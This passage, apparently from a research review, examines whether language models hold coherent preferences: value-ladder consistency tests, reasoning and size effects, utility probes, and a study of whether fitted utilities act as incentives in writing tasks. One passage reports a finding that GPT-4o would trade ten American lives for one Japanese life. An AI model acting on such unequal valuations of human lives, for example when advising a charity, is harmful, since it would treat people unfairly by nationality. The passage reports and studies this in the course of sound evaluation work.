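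A likely explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the payoffs, which are also in dollars, while a choice draws more attention to the chance of winning. The models may also have learned the human pattern from their training data, or each answer may come from one of several internally consistent ways of valuing bets. In any of these cases, replacing direct scores with pairwise comparison can change which item ranks higher, in addition to removing noise.

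#### Making an option better and watching the choices

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. One of the resulting "value ladders" has seven steps, from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling the most intense happiness of their life. The researchers kept 100 ladders after using GPT-5.5 to confirm the order of the steps.

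When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, asking ten times in each order. If a model prefers some happiness to the alternative, it should prefer greater happiness at least as often. A ladder passed against an alternative only if the model never chose a higher step over that alternative less often than it chose the step below.

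On average, ladders passed only 59.5% of the time. In one example from *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between saving an alligator from death and various levels of human happiness. Its rate of choosing happiness fell when ordinary happiness replaced a milder version, and fell again at the final step, to the most intense happiness.

The test is strict, because a small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six increases, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at only about 8% of them. The test can also be too lenient, since a model that always chooses the alternative never has a dip. The result is therefore compatible with preferences that usually change in the right direction but are unreliable in detail.

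Ladders also test the indifference argument better than a single example with a car. If a model is indifferent or has a constant slot bias, it should reject the laddered option in both orders at the low steps, perhaps pick the same slot in both orders for a while, and then choose the laddered option in both, without ever going back to an earlier pattern. A bias that varies with the text, noise, or a real inconsistency could make it go back. Plotting the two orders separately would show how often position is responsible.

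Reasoning raised the pass rate at every size of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% for nano, from 54.1% to 74.3% for mini, and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the full model. Size did not reliably predict the pass rate, since mini did better than the full model both with and without reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that coherence rose steadily in more capable models, but the two tests measure different things. A utility function can predict most choices among 500 very different outcomes and still be wrong about small improvements to one outcome.

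### Do the preferences affect anything else a model does?

Saying that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life suggests that it would act on this rate, for example when advising a charity, but the forced choices don't test whether it would. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered in free text, they chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the questions were hypothetical, such as which painting to save from a fire, so the results mainly show that two ways of asking about preferences agree.

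They also found that a simple linear calculation on a large model's internal activity could estimate the utility of each outcome, and that these estimates predicted the model's choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to those choices. This supports the view that the choices draw on something consistent inside the model. It doesn't show that this is the model's own preference, because a capable model would also need to represent how good an outcome sounds to people.

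Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities work as incentives. They fitted utilities over religions, nationalities, animal species and policies for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, or to translate from Chinese. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had sometimes ranked this outcome highly and sometimes near the bottom.

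Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7–53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. Work written after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to write better. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse than promising nothing, so the models didn't simply ignore the promises.

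These results confirm that the choices are consistent, but make it less likely that the choices reflect goals the models pursue elsewhere. A model might still hold a preference without working harder for it, just as a person might prefer one charity to another but write the same essay whichever one receives the donation. It might also treat the promise as false. Zhou and Ackerman measured writing quality, so a model could still favour some groups when allocating money or medical care. Testing that would require giving a model such a task, varying the nationality of the people involved, and recording its decisions.
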